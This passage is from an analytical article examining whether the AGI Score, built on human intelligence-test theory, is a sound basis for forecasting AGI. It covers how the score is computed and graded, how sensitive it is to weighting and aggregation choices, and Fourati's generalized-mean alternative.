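# Are AGI scores based on human intelligence tests a sound basis for forecasting when AGI will arrive?

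## What is an AGI Score, and what has been claimed from it?

The AGI Score rates an artificial intelligence (AI) system from 0 to 100% on the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do roughly the full range of thinking that people can. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed the score with 32 co-authors in October 2025. They gave 27% to OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 57% to its GPT-5, released in August 2025.

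People have used the term AGI for decades without a common test for it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Researchers disagree widely about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, programs that learn to continue a text and turn out to be able to do much else. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent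 system would need far less training text and computing power than today's models.

Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to settle what "AGI" means by drawing on psychology, where researchers have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them.

### The theory behind the ten abilities

The borrowed framework is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It rests on an old observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. They use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could produce it.

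In the simplest case there is one such ability, usually written *g*. Each person's score on test *j*, expressed as a distance from the average, then has two parts:

$x_j = \lambda_j g + e_j$

Here $\lambda_j$, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and $e_j$ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other and with *g*, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates at 0.56 with a number-series test and at 0.48 with a block puzzle, and the series and the puzzle correlate at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for the series and 0.6 for the puzzle reproduce all three figures (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and so on). The analyst has inferred *g*, not observed it directly, because one hidden quantity is enough to account for all three correlations.

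With dozens of tests, one factor is no longer enough to explain how the scores correlate. For example, vocabulary and general knowledge scores correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* would predict, and so do scores on different tests of mental rotation. The analyst adds another factor for each such cluster. These factors also correlate with one another, so the analyst can repeat the procedure on them to get a higher level of factors.

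CHC theory has three levels for this reason. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes a different way to combine the ten ability scores, describes a general factor at the top, then broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, then dozens of narrow abilities. For example, hearing the separate sounds in a word is a narrow ability within the broad ability of auditory processing. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is what they have learned. His student John Horn added more broad abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and published the three-level scheme in 1993. Parts of the theory are disputed (Horn never accepted the general factor), but nearly all the major IQ tests now follow it.

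Factor analysis works on differences between people. If everyone who took the tests had exactly the same level of some ability, that ability would produce no correlations and the analysis would yield no factor for it, however much people relied on it in daily life.

### Why an IQ is a rank

Differences between people also determine what a human test score means. A raw score, say 48 correct answers out of 60, tells a psychologist little until there is something to compare it with. Test publishers therefore give the test to a large sample of people, the norming sample, and convert each raw score into a position within that sample. For IQ the conversion sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15:

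IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) ÷ sample standard deviation

If the sample averaged 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8, then 48 correct answers give an IQ of 115, which is higher than about 84% of people of the same age. If a later sample averages 44 with the same standard deviation, 48 correct answers give an IQ of 107.5, so the person's rank drops even though their performance hasn't changed. This happened for much of the 20th century, as each new generation beat the norms of the one before, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect.

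An IQ of 100 marks the middle of a population, not an amount of intelligence, so we can't say that a person with an IQ of 140 has twice as much intelligence as a person with an IQ of 70. Equal increases in IQ also produce different changes in rank. Going from 100 to 115 moves a person past about a third of the population, while going from 130 to 145 moves them past about 2%.

Hendrycks and his co-authors kept the abilities and many of the test formats but dropped this conversion. An AI system earns points on the AGI Score by doing specified tasks well enough, regardless of how other test-takers do. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it has an IQ of 57 or that it outperforms 57% of people.

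### The definition and how its authors presented it

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as any AI system that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is how many kinds of thinking a system can do, and proficiency is how well it does each. The definition covers only thinking, so a system could qualify without having a body or making money for anyone.

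To turn this into a number, they derived ten components from the CHC broad abilities and made each worth 10 points out of 100. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which uses the published scores as data for a mathematical model, reports that the group left out six physical or sensory abilities and built its ten components from the rest. Some of the ten have close counterparts in the older theory. On-the-spot reasoning corresponds to Cattell's fluid intelligence, and general knowledge to his crystallized intelligence.

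The paper's list of authors helped it find an audience. It includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI; Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who did much to shape current CHC theory. The project's website reports scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 generation.

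According to the paper's summary, the two scores "concretely quantify" both the rapid progress of AI and the substantial gap that remains before AGI. Hendrycks was blunter in his public announcement, where he put GPT-4 at "27% of the way to AGI". The editors of his organisation's newsletter complained that AGI had become a constantly moving goalpost, and presented the framework as a way to measure the gap between current AI and human thinking (Center for AI Safety, *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, 16 October 2025). They gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, while the paper now reports 57%. One subscriber commented that "you either have AGI or you don't", but conceded that people need some indicator of progress.

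Six days later, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) used the score in a forecast. Their article, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, says the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI" and ends with forecast dates. Adam Khoja is one of the paper's 33 authors, and Laura Hiscott works for the magazine that ran the article. Hendrycks contributed substantially to drafting the article, though it presents its opinions as Khoja's own and not necessarily those of the other co-authors.

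### What a timeline forecast contains

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated event happens. Many well-known predictions about AI don't meet this definition. Khoja and Hiscott quote two from the autumn of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AGI was around a decade away, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AI to outdo Nobel laureates in many fields by late 2026 or 2027. These predictions may not conflict, because they describe different events and neither, as quoted, includes a probability.

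Forecasts can differ by decades depending on which event is being forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, discuss a large survey in which AI researchers were asked about two milestones. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to put such machines to work. Rewording the question can shift the answers by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

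A forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. For the AGI Score, the rule has to specify which model counts, what total it must reach and whose grading decides, because two people can give the same model different totals. Without such a rule, a forecaster whose date has passed can always claim that AGI is still to come or has already arrived.

Forecasters usually give a cumulative probability, the chance that an event happens by a given date. A single year is ambiguous, because "2030" could be a year the forecaster is nearly certain of or the middle of a range that runs to the end of the century. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This implies a 30% chance that it first happens in 2029 or 2030, and a 20% chance that it happens later or never.

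Khoja allowed a one-in-five chance that 2030 would end without such a model, so that outcome alone would not show that he reasoned badly. Testing a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts, to see whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Nobody can do this for AGI yet because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts.

### Three readings of "57%"

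Between October 16 and October 22, people used the same AGI Score in three ways that have different requirements: as a grade, as a measure of the distance to AGI, and as a basis for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

As a test result, a score of 57% means that GPT-5 earned 57 of 100 possible points. This is true as long as the graders applied the paper's tasks and point values correctly. Drawing conclusions about GPT-5's memory or reasoning from the score also requires construct validity, meaning that the tasks measure in a machine the abilities they are named after. Neither use of the score requires knowing how hard the remaining 43 points will be to earn.

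Calling a system "halfway to AGI" treats its score as a distance. This is valid only if zero is a real starting point, AGI begins at 100%, and ten points for reading and writing represent as much progress as ten points for long-term memory. The meaning of "halfway" also depends on whether progress is measured in ability, research effort or time, since a system that is halfway by one of these measures might be nowhere near halfway by another.

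To predict a date, even a forecaster who knew for certain that 43% of the distance to a score of 100% remained would need to know how fast AI developers are covering it, and whether they will speed up or get stuck on a last difficult stretch. The forecaster would also have to show that a score near 100% coincides with what people mean when they ask when AGI will arrive. Khoja and Hiscott estimate the pace by judging, one ability at a time, how much work each gap will take. Another forecaster might simply extrapolate from the rise from 27% to 57%.

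## How is the score worked out?

An AGI Score is the sum of the points a model earns on 47 skills. Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10 points and divide them among narrower skills. The number of skills per ability ranges from two for retrieving long-term memories to ten for speed. Most skills are worth one or two points, and a grader decides how many a model has earned for each.

| Component (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
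|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what will happen to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | Find the length of a battery's warranty in a product manual | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 | +2 |
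| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick heard two days earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern can't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what someone says in a noisy room | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 | 0 |
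| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

These components don't match the broad abilities of CHC theory one for one. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces an older list by McGrew of 16 broad abilities, which counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Hendrycks's group separates the two, so long-term memory accounts for 20 of the 100 points. GPT-5 is weak at both, so separating them lowers its score. If storage and retrieval shared one of nine equal components, the same grades would give GPT-5 55 points out of 90, or about 61%.

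### What earns a point

Some points depend on exams written for people. A model earns a point for physics if it gets the top mark of 5 on both Advanced Placement physics exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. It can earn a point each for chemistry and biology in the same way, but science is capped at 2 points, so a model that fails both physics exams can still get full marks for science. A model gets all three writing points if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools.

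For other points, the graders use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. A model earns both points for arithmetic if it scores more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The graders test speech recognition with LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. A model earns 2 points if it gets a smaller share of the words wrong than humans do on the clean recordings (5.83%), and 2 more if it does the same on the harder ones (12.69%).

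Many skills have neither an exam nor a benchmark. For these, the appendices describe the skill and give a few examples, and the grader tries the model on similar tasks. A model can earn 2 points this way for a natural-sounding voice, and another point for holding a conversation without long delays or interruptions.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose task descriptions over a fixed set of benchmarks because developers can train a model on questions very close to those in a public benchmark, and the model can then do well without having the skill. The group therefore usually treats passing a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient to show the skill. In the appendices, though, it counts a fair number of the thresholds as sufficient, provided that the model hasn't memorised the answers and still copes when the grader rewords the questions. With task descriptions, a grader in 2028 can use whatever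 tests are best by then. Two scores from different years may rest on different tests, so a forecaster would have to check this before comparing them.

The thresholds also make the score move in jumps. To earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, without looking anything up. There is no partial credit, so cutting the rate from 40% to 6% would add nothing to the score, while a further cut to 4% would add all 4 points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero, but GPT-5 could still hallucinate far less than GPT-4.

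The vision score has similar jumps. The 2 points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether a model can read a clock face. A model that does excellently on the other four but scores 79% on clock reading gets none of these points. Perception is worth 4 points and covers five tasks, such as captioning a picture or noticing that an event in a video is physically impossible. A model gets 2 points if it is proficient at one task and the other 2 only if it is proficient at all five, so learning a second, third and fourth task adds no points.

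### Seven points for reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning rose more than any other component, from 0 to 7. It has five parts:

| Skill | Points | Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 90th percentile among people on Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 0 | 2 |
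| Planning | 1 | 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench's block-stacking problems | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

Deduction is reasoning from stated premises to a conclusion that must follow. The human level on LogiQA 2.0, which tests this, is 86%. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. In one example, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and takes it to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the model has to say whether Mary is likely to know this. Planning tasks include arranging a 14-day trip to three cities, using the direct flights between them and leaving time to meet a friend.

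Induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, carries the most points. Raven's Progressive Matrices are an old test in which people see a grid of shapes with one piece missing and pick the piece that completes it. Hendrycks's group wrote two private sets of these puzzles, each in a verbal and a visual version, and worked out what percentage of people the model outperforms. On each version, the model earns no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th up.

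GPT-5 earned 2 of these 4 points, probably for the verbal version. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, a report on Khoja's analysis, describes GPT-5's reasoning as close to human level in text but weak when the patterns are pictures. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 has trouble perceiving the pictures rather than reasoning about them. If so, it loses points twice for one weakness, under vision and under reasoning. Other tasks can have the same problem, because at least 12 points outside the vision and hearing components depend on images, video or sound: 8 for working memory, 2 for the visual half of induction, 1 for remembering the plot of a film and 1 for naming objects quickly.

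GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning shows only that it met none of the thresholds. A model that outperformed 49% of people on both versions of Raven's matrices would also get zero for induction, and a model that scored 85% on LogiQA 2.0 could miss both points for deduction. Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-4's on-the-spot reasoning "negligible", but the zero alone doesn't support that. Some of the seven-point rise could come from GPT-5 passing thresholds that GPT-4 had nearly met.

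Adaptation is the only skill in the table for which GPT-5 scored zero. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards without being told whether to go by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule later changes without warning. A good test-taker notices, drops the old rule and looks for the new one.

### No points for long-term memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in something new and still have it later. The 10 points have three parts:

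- **Associative memory (4 points)** is linking things that had no previous connection. A model might have to match faces to names, follow a user's standing preference for the Oxford comma, or carry out a procedure that it learned the week before.
- **Meaningful memory (3 points)** is keeping the gist of something. One test is a new 3,000-word story, with questions about the plot and the characters' motives after a delay.
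- **Verbatim memory (3 points)** is exact recall, for example of a phone number, a set of 10 to 20 words or the layout of a circuit diagram.

The delay usually consists of 48 hours' or a week's worth of experiences. Before asking the questions, the grader must switch off external tools and start a new session, so that the model can't reread the earlier conversation. Under these conditions, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts. According to ZDNet Korea, this is because developers freeze these models after training, so they don't learn from later experiences. A new session doesn't include what a user told the model yesterday unless other software supplies it again.

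The zero for storing new memories differs from GPT-4's zero for reasoning. A model may reason fairly well and still score zero because it misses every threshold, but a model whose weights are fixed and that starts each session afresh cannot store new memories at all.

Memory will be harder to grade once a model can remember something. It isn't clear whether giving a machine 48 hours of experience means waiting two days or feeding it two days' worth of reading. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through 480,000 words in two days, while a model can take in that much text far faster. Most of the memory tests also lack a numerical pass mark. The test with a set of words does have one, as the model should recall at least 90% of the words and at least 90% of what it recalls should be correct. For the story, the grader has to decide whether the model has recalled the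 main points.

### Where the 30 points came from

Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero on both because, as graded, it could neither take in nor produce images or sound. GPT-5 scored 4 points for transcribing speech, 2 for its voice, 2 for perceiving images or video and 2 for generating them.

The two-point rise in working memory also comes from new kinds of input. GPT-4 already had full marks for holding and rearranging short pieces of text. GPT-5 gained 1 point for remembering visual material and 1 for tasks that combine different kinds of input, such as matching pictures to words. In total, 12 of the 30 points come from kinds of input and output that GPT-4 didn't have.

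This counts as progress under the definition, because a well-educated adult can normally see and hear. But a developer can add images and sound to a text-only model just once, so later gains in vision and hearing will have to come from improving abilities the model already has.

The other 18 points are mostly for better work with text: 7 for reasoning, 6 for mathematics, 4 for reading and writing, and 1 for general knowledge. In mathematics, GPT-4 had full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. GPT-5 has all 10 points. In reading and writing, GPT-4 lost points because it had trouble with the letters inside words (such as counting the r's in "raspberry"), could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and proofread poorly. GPT-5 has none of these problems. Its better handling of long documents therefore counts as a gain in reading,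 although readers might expect to find it under working memory.

The point gained in knowledge comes from the part on culture, half of which covers recent events. Graders let the model search the web for those questions, so even this small gain may not reflect anything GPT-5 learned in training.

GPT-5 has the maximum score on two components, including mathematics. A model that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that can do undergraduate calculus, so further progress in mathematics can't raise the total. Of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing, 23 are in storage, retrieval and speed, the three components on which it scored the same as GPT-4.

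The speed score covers ten skills, and a model earns 1 point for each one it performs at least as quickly as the average well-educated adult. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. GPT-4 couldn't do the tests that use images or sound, and GPT-5 did them too slowly. The time a model spends "thinking" before it answers also counts against it. GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its thinking mode, so using that mode can lower its speed score even though it helps with hard problems.

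### How much depends on the grader

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade models for themselves and accept that their totals may differ. Readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. The published scores don't include a margin of error.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for building on a century of test construction and for specifying exactly which people it compares machines with. But the definition doesn't state whether it is enough for a model to do a task when prompted, so graders could score the same model differently. One might ask a question once in plain words, while another might keep rewording it until the model succeeds. The audit also separates CHC theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests,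 weight them and certify a result. It rightly calls for those decisions to be disclosed, because the evidence for the theory can't be used to decide whether SimpleQA's cut-off should be 5% or 10%.

Outsiders can't fully repeat the original grading either, because the Raven's puzzles, which are worth 4 points, are private. This keeps the puzzles out of training data, but it means anyone else has to find a substitute test.

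As a rough illustration, if two graders disagree by one point on five of the 47 marks, and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, their totals will differ by one point about 63% of the time, by three points about 31% and by five points about 6%. If one grader is stricter on all five, the totals will always differ by five points. Differences of this size don't undermine the finding that GPT-5 scores far higher than GPT-4, but they could matter a great deal for Khoja's forecast, which depends on whether a model scores above 95%. Two graders could score the same model at 94% and 97%, and so disagree about whether the forecast event had happened.

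GPT-5's total has already dropped from 58% to 57%, which matches the sum of its ten component scores, although the paper's discussion section still gives the old figure. Regrading one task or correcting a sum could explain the difference. One point is a small share of the total, but it equals GPT-5's entire gain over GPT-4 in general knowledge.

### The limits that its authors state

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every component 10 points to favour breadth, and because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might be a reason to give it more weight, but they point out that it needn't do so in AI. They say that many other weightings are possible and that some could be reasonable.

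They also say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, rather than just any university graduate. Under the test's thresholds, a graduate at the 70th percentile on Raven's matrices would get only 2 of the 4 points for induction, and full marks for algebra and geometry require solving competition-level problems. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%, which fits poorly with a definition of AGI as matching a well-educated adult.

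The test also leaves out every physical skill except moving a mouse pointer quickly, which is worth a point and can be done with a virtual mouse. The examples are in English, and some assume familiarity with American culture. The knowledge questions sample only some subjects.

Their most important warning is that the total score "could be misleading". They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia, starting each session with no memory of the last. They therefore recommend publishing a system's cognitive profile, the list of its ten separate scores, along with the total. The profile is also more useful to a forecaster, because it can show that a model has stopped improving in mathematics because it already has the maximum score, and in memory because it can't yet do the task.

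### No published score for a later model

Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for any model after GPT-5, on the project's website or elsewhere. Even *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, took its figures for a frontier model from the original table.

The debate over GPT-6 Astra has centred on a different test, ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9%, but that result relied on special software around the model. With the benchmark's standard software, Astra scored 62.7%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said even a near-perfect result doesn't prove that a system is AGI.

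Hendrycks's group had said that ARC-AGI-3 was related to its adaptation task, on which GPT-5 scored zero. But adaptation is worth only 1 point out of 100, and the official test for it is card sorting. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, which OpenAI presented as part of its case for a new era, might therefore raise an AGI Score from 57% to 58%. Astra may well have gained many more points elsewhere, but no one has worked out its score.

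In late 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, but nobody can check the prediction on their scale without a score for a 2026 model.

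## Does 57% mean more than half of the way?

GPT-5 earned more than half of the points, but nobody has shown that it is more than half of the way to AGI. Whether it is depends on how much progress each missing point represents and how one combines the ten component scores. Reasonable choices put GPT-5 on either side of 50%.

### Order and distance

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom, but not whether the winner finished one second or ten minutes ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30, and 50 degrees is halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water.

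A score of 57% means more than half of the way only if every point on the AGI Score represents a comparable amount of ability or work. GPT-5 is missing one point for reacting quickly to a single signal and four for linking new pieces of information and remembering the links days later. The second gap counts as four times the first because Hendrycks and colleagues assigned the points that way, without measuring how much ability or work each point represents.

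Suppose every point takes the same research effort, except the ten points for long-term memory storage, which each take ten times as much. GPT-5 would then be 30% of the way to a full score (57 units of effort out of 190). If instead a single discovery delivered all ten memory points and took only as much effort as one ordinary point, GPT-5 would be 63% of the way (57 out of 91).

The bottom of the scale is uncertain too, because a model can get no credit for a near miss. A model that narrowly missed a point on every one of the 47 skills would score 0%, even though it could do a great deal.

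GPT-5's average of 57% depends heavily on the interval assumption. If we write each component score as a fraction of 1 and square it, the average drops to 42%, and taking square roots instead raises it to 70%. Both changes keep the scores on each component in the same order and leave 0 and 100% where they were. If the component scores are only ordinal, there is no reason to prefer 57% to either of the other figures.

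### The case for a plain average

The AGI Score is the simple average of the ten component scores, so anyone can check it by hand and see which component each point came from. Small grading mistakes also have little effect, since a one-point error changes the total by only one point.

A plain average with a cap on each component also rewards breadth, since full marks in mathematics earn a model only 10 of the 100 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition for a related reason. The definition's ten components come from earlier psychological theory, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing a favoured model fail it.

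Equal weights are a reasonable default, but they are still a choice. They make speed at simple tasks count exactly as much as reasoning.

### The case against it

An average lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another, to a degree called its compensability. A plain average compensates completely, so ten points gained on mathematics cancel out ten lost on memory. GPT-5 therefore gets the same total as an imaginary model that scores 57% on every component, although that model can store new memories and GPT-5 can't.

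Hendrycks and colleagues are uneasy about this themselves. They compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts, and they describe several parts of current AI as highly defective. If that comparison is right, adding up scores for the parts is the wrong way to measure overall ability, because one defective part can limit the whole system, as a missing fuel pump stops a car.

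Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, develops this objection in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that mental abilities depend on one another: reasoning needs working memory, abstraction needs perception, and learning needs long-term memory. He also cites the positive manifold, the tendency of people who score well on one mental test to score well on others.

The argument that some abilities depend on others is better than the one from the positive manifold, the tendency of people's scores on different cognitive tests to correlate. Two abilities can correlate across people because they share a cause, such as health or schooling, even if neither depends on the other. The correlations were also measured in people, so they can't show that a machine with poor hearing must reason badly.

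How far one ability can stand in for another also depends on the task. A model can translate a single letter without retaining it afterwards, but it will struggle to run a six-month project without a lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a strength to cover a weakness, as when developers feed a model a very long text because it doesn't retain earlier sessions. They think such workarounds are costly and break down over days or weeks. But a workaround that breaks down over weeks may work well for an afternoon, so strengths can sometimes compensate for weaknesses, and no single degree of compensation is right for every purpose.

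### How much the weights matter

As percentages, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, in the order of the components. Changing the weights moves both models' totals:

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten components equal | 27% | 57% |
| Without long-term memory storage | 30% | 63% |
| Long-term memory storage counted twice | 25% | 52% |
| Without general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 13% | 40% |

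One could defend any of these. A company that plans to give its model a separate memory system might leave out memory storage. Someone who thinks that learning from experience is central to intelligence might count it twice. The last row leaves out the three components in which, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, models benefit most from the vast amount of training text. GPT-5's score on the other seven is well below 50%.

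These examples change only a few weights at a time. If each component can be worth anything from 5 to 15 points, with the total fixed at 100, GPT-5's score can range from 43.5% to 70.5% and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. The two ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under any weights within these limits, but whether it has passed the midpoint depends on which weights are chosen.

### Fourati's alternative

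Fourati replaces the plain average with a family of averages that allow less and less compensation. If a model has *n* component scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, its generalized mean is

$AGI_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$

The exponent *p* sets how much high scores can offset low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. As *p* falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

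For example, a model with two scores, 100 and 25, has a plain average of 62.5, a geometric mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 40. A model that scored 62.5 on both would get 62.5 on all three measures, because the geometric and harmonic means only penalise uneven scores.

Fourati doesn't pick one value of *p*. He draws the curve of results from −1 to 1 and takes its average height, which he calls the area under the curve (AUC):

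$AGI_{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} AGI_p \, dp$

He considers the plain average too lenient and the harmonic mean too harsh, since a single very low score can pull the harmonic mean almost to zero. Averaging over the range is meant as a compromise. He used the earlier total of 58% for GPT-5 and got these results:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
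| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

On this measure, GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI. The same method gives 23% with the corrected scores, which add up to 57%.

The score depends heavily on the range of *p*. GPT-5's results are close to zero for almost all the negative values in the range, so including them roughly halves its score. If the range ran from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would get 45%. Fourati gives sensible reasons for avoiding the extremes, but they would also allow lower limits other than −1.

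### What happens when a score is zero

GPT-5 has a zero for long-term memory storage, and multiplying by zero gives zero. The geometric mean of its ten scores is therefore zero, however good the other nine are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with a small positive number, or floor, of 0.000001. He describes it as a minimal detectable level of competence. The floor is so small that one might expect it not to matter, but the geometric mean depends heavily on it:

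| Floor, with scores from 0 to 1 | Geometric mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 24% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |

These figures use GPT-5's 57% profile. None of the floors is based on a measurement of GPT-5's memory, so a geometric mean of 15% or 39% depends as much on the choice of floor as on the model. The result also depends on the scale used for the scores. Fourati states his formula for scores from 0 to 100, where his floor would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%, but the 16% he reports fits scores from 0 to 1.

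The area under the curve is much steadier and barely changes as long as the floor is tiny. But a floor of 0.01 has the same effect as a real memory score of 1%, which adds 13 points. The measure is therefore extremely sensitive to the first trace of a previously missing ability.

Fourati noticed this sensitivity and took it as a good sign. He simulated a future model, labelled "GPT-6?", by raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% and keeping its other scores the same. Both the curve and the area under it rose substantially, and he concluded that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can improve balance disproportionately.

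Working through the example with the 57% profile shows how disproportionate they are:

| Long-term memory storage | AGI Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 23% |
| 10% | 58% | 48% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

The first point for memory adds 25 points to the overall score, more than doubling it, while the next two together add only 6. A model could earn that first point by recalling a few phone numbers after a two-day delay. By Fourati's own figures, everything that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 (in mathematics, reasoning, sight and hearing) added only 17 points. It is hard to believe that recalling a few phone numbers would move a model from a quarter of the way to AGI to nearly half.

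Fourati's measure does better with the amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. That system has perfect scores on everything except memory storage, and it gets 38% instead of 90%, so a reader would at least know that something was badly wrong. The ten separate scores would also show that the problem was memory storage.

Fourati also applies the geometric mean within the components, to check for gaps that their scores don't show. GPT-5's score falls from 60% to about 1% for hearing, from 40% to about 1% for vision, and from 70% to 19% for reasoning. He concludes that even 24% is an upper limit on GPT-5's general competence.

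GPT-4's general knowledge results suggest that a geometric mean can be misleading. GPT-4 got full marks for commonsense, science, social science and history, and none for culture. Its plain average is 80%, but its geometric mean is 6%. We wouldn't say that a person with the same results had 6% of a normal adult's general knowledge. Near misses make the problem worse, because they lower a plain average by a few points but can wipe out nearly all of a geometric mean.

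### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

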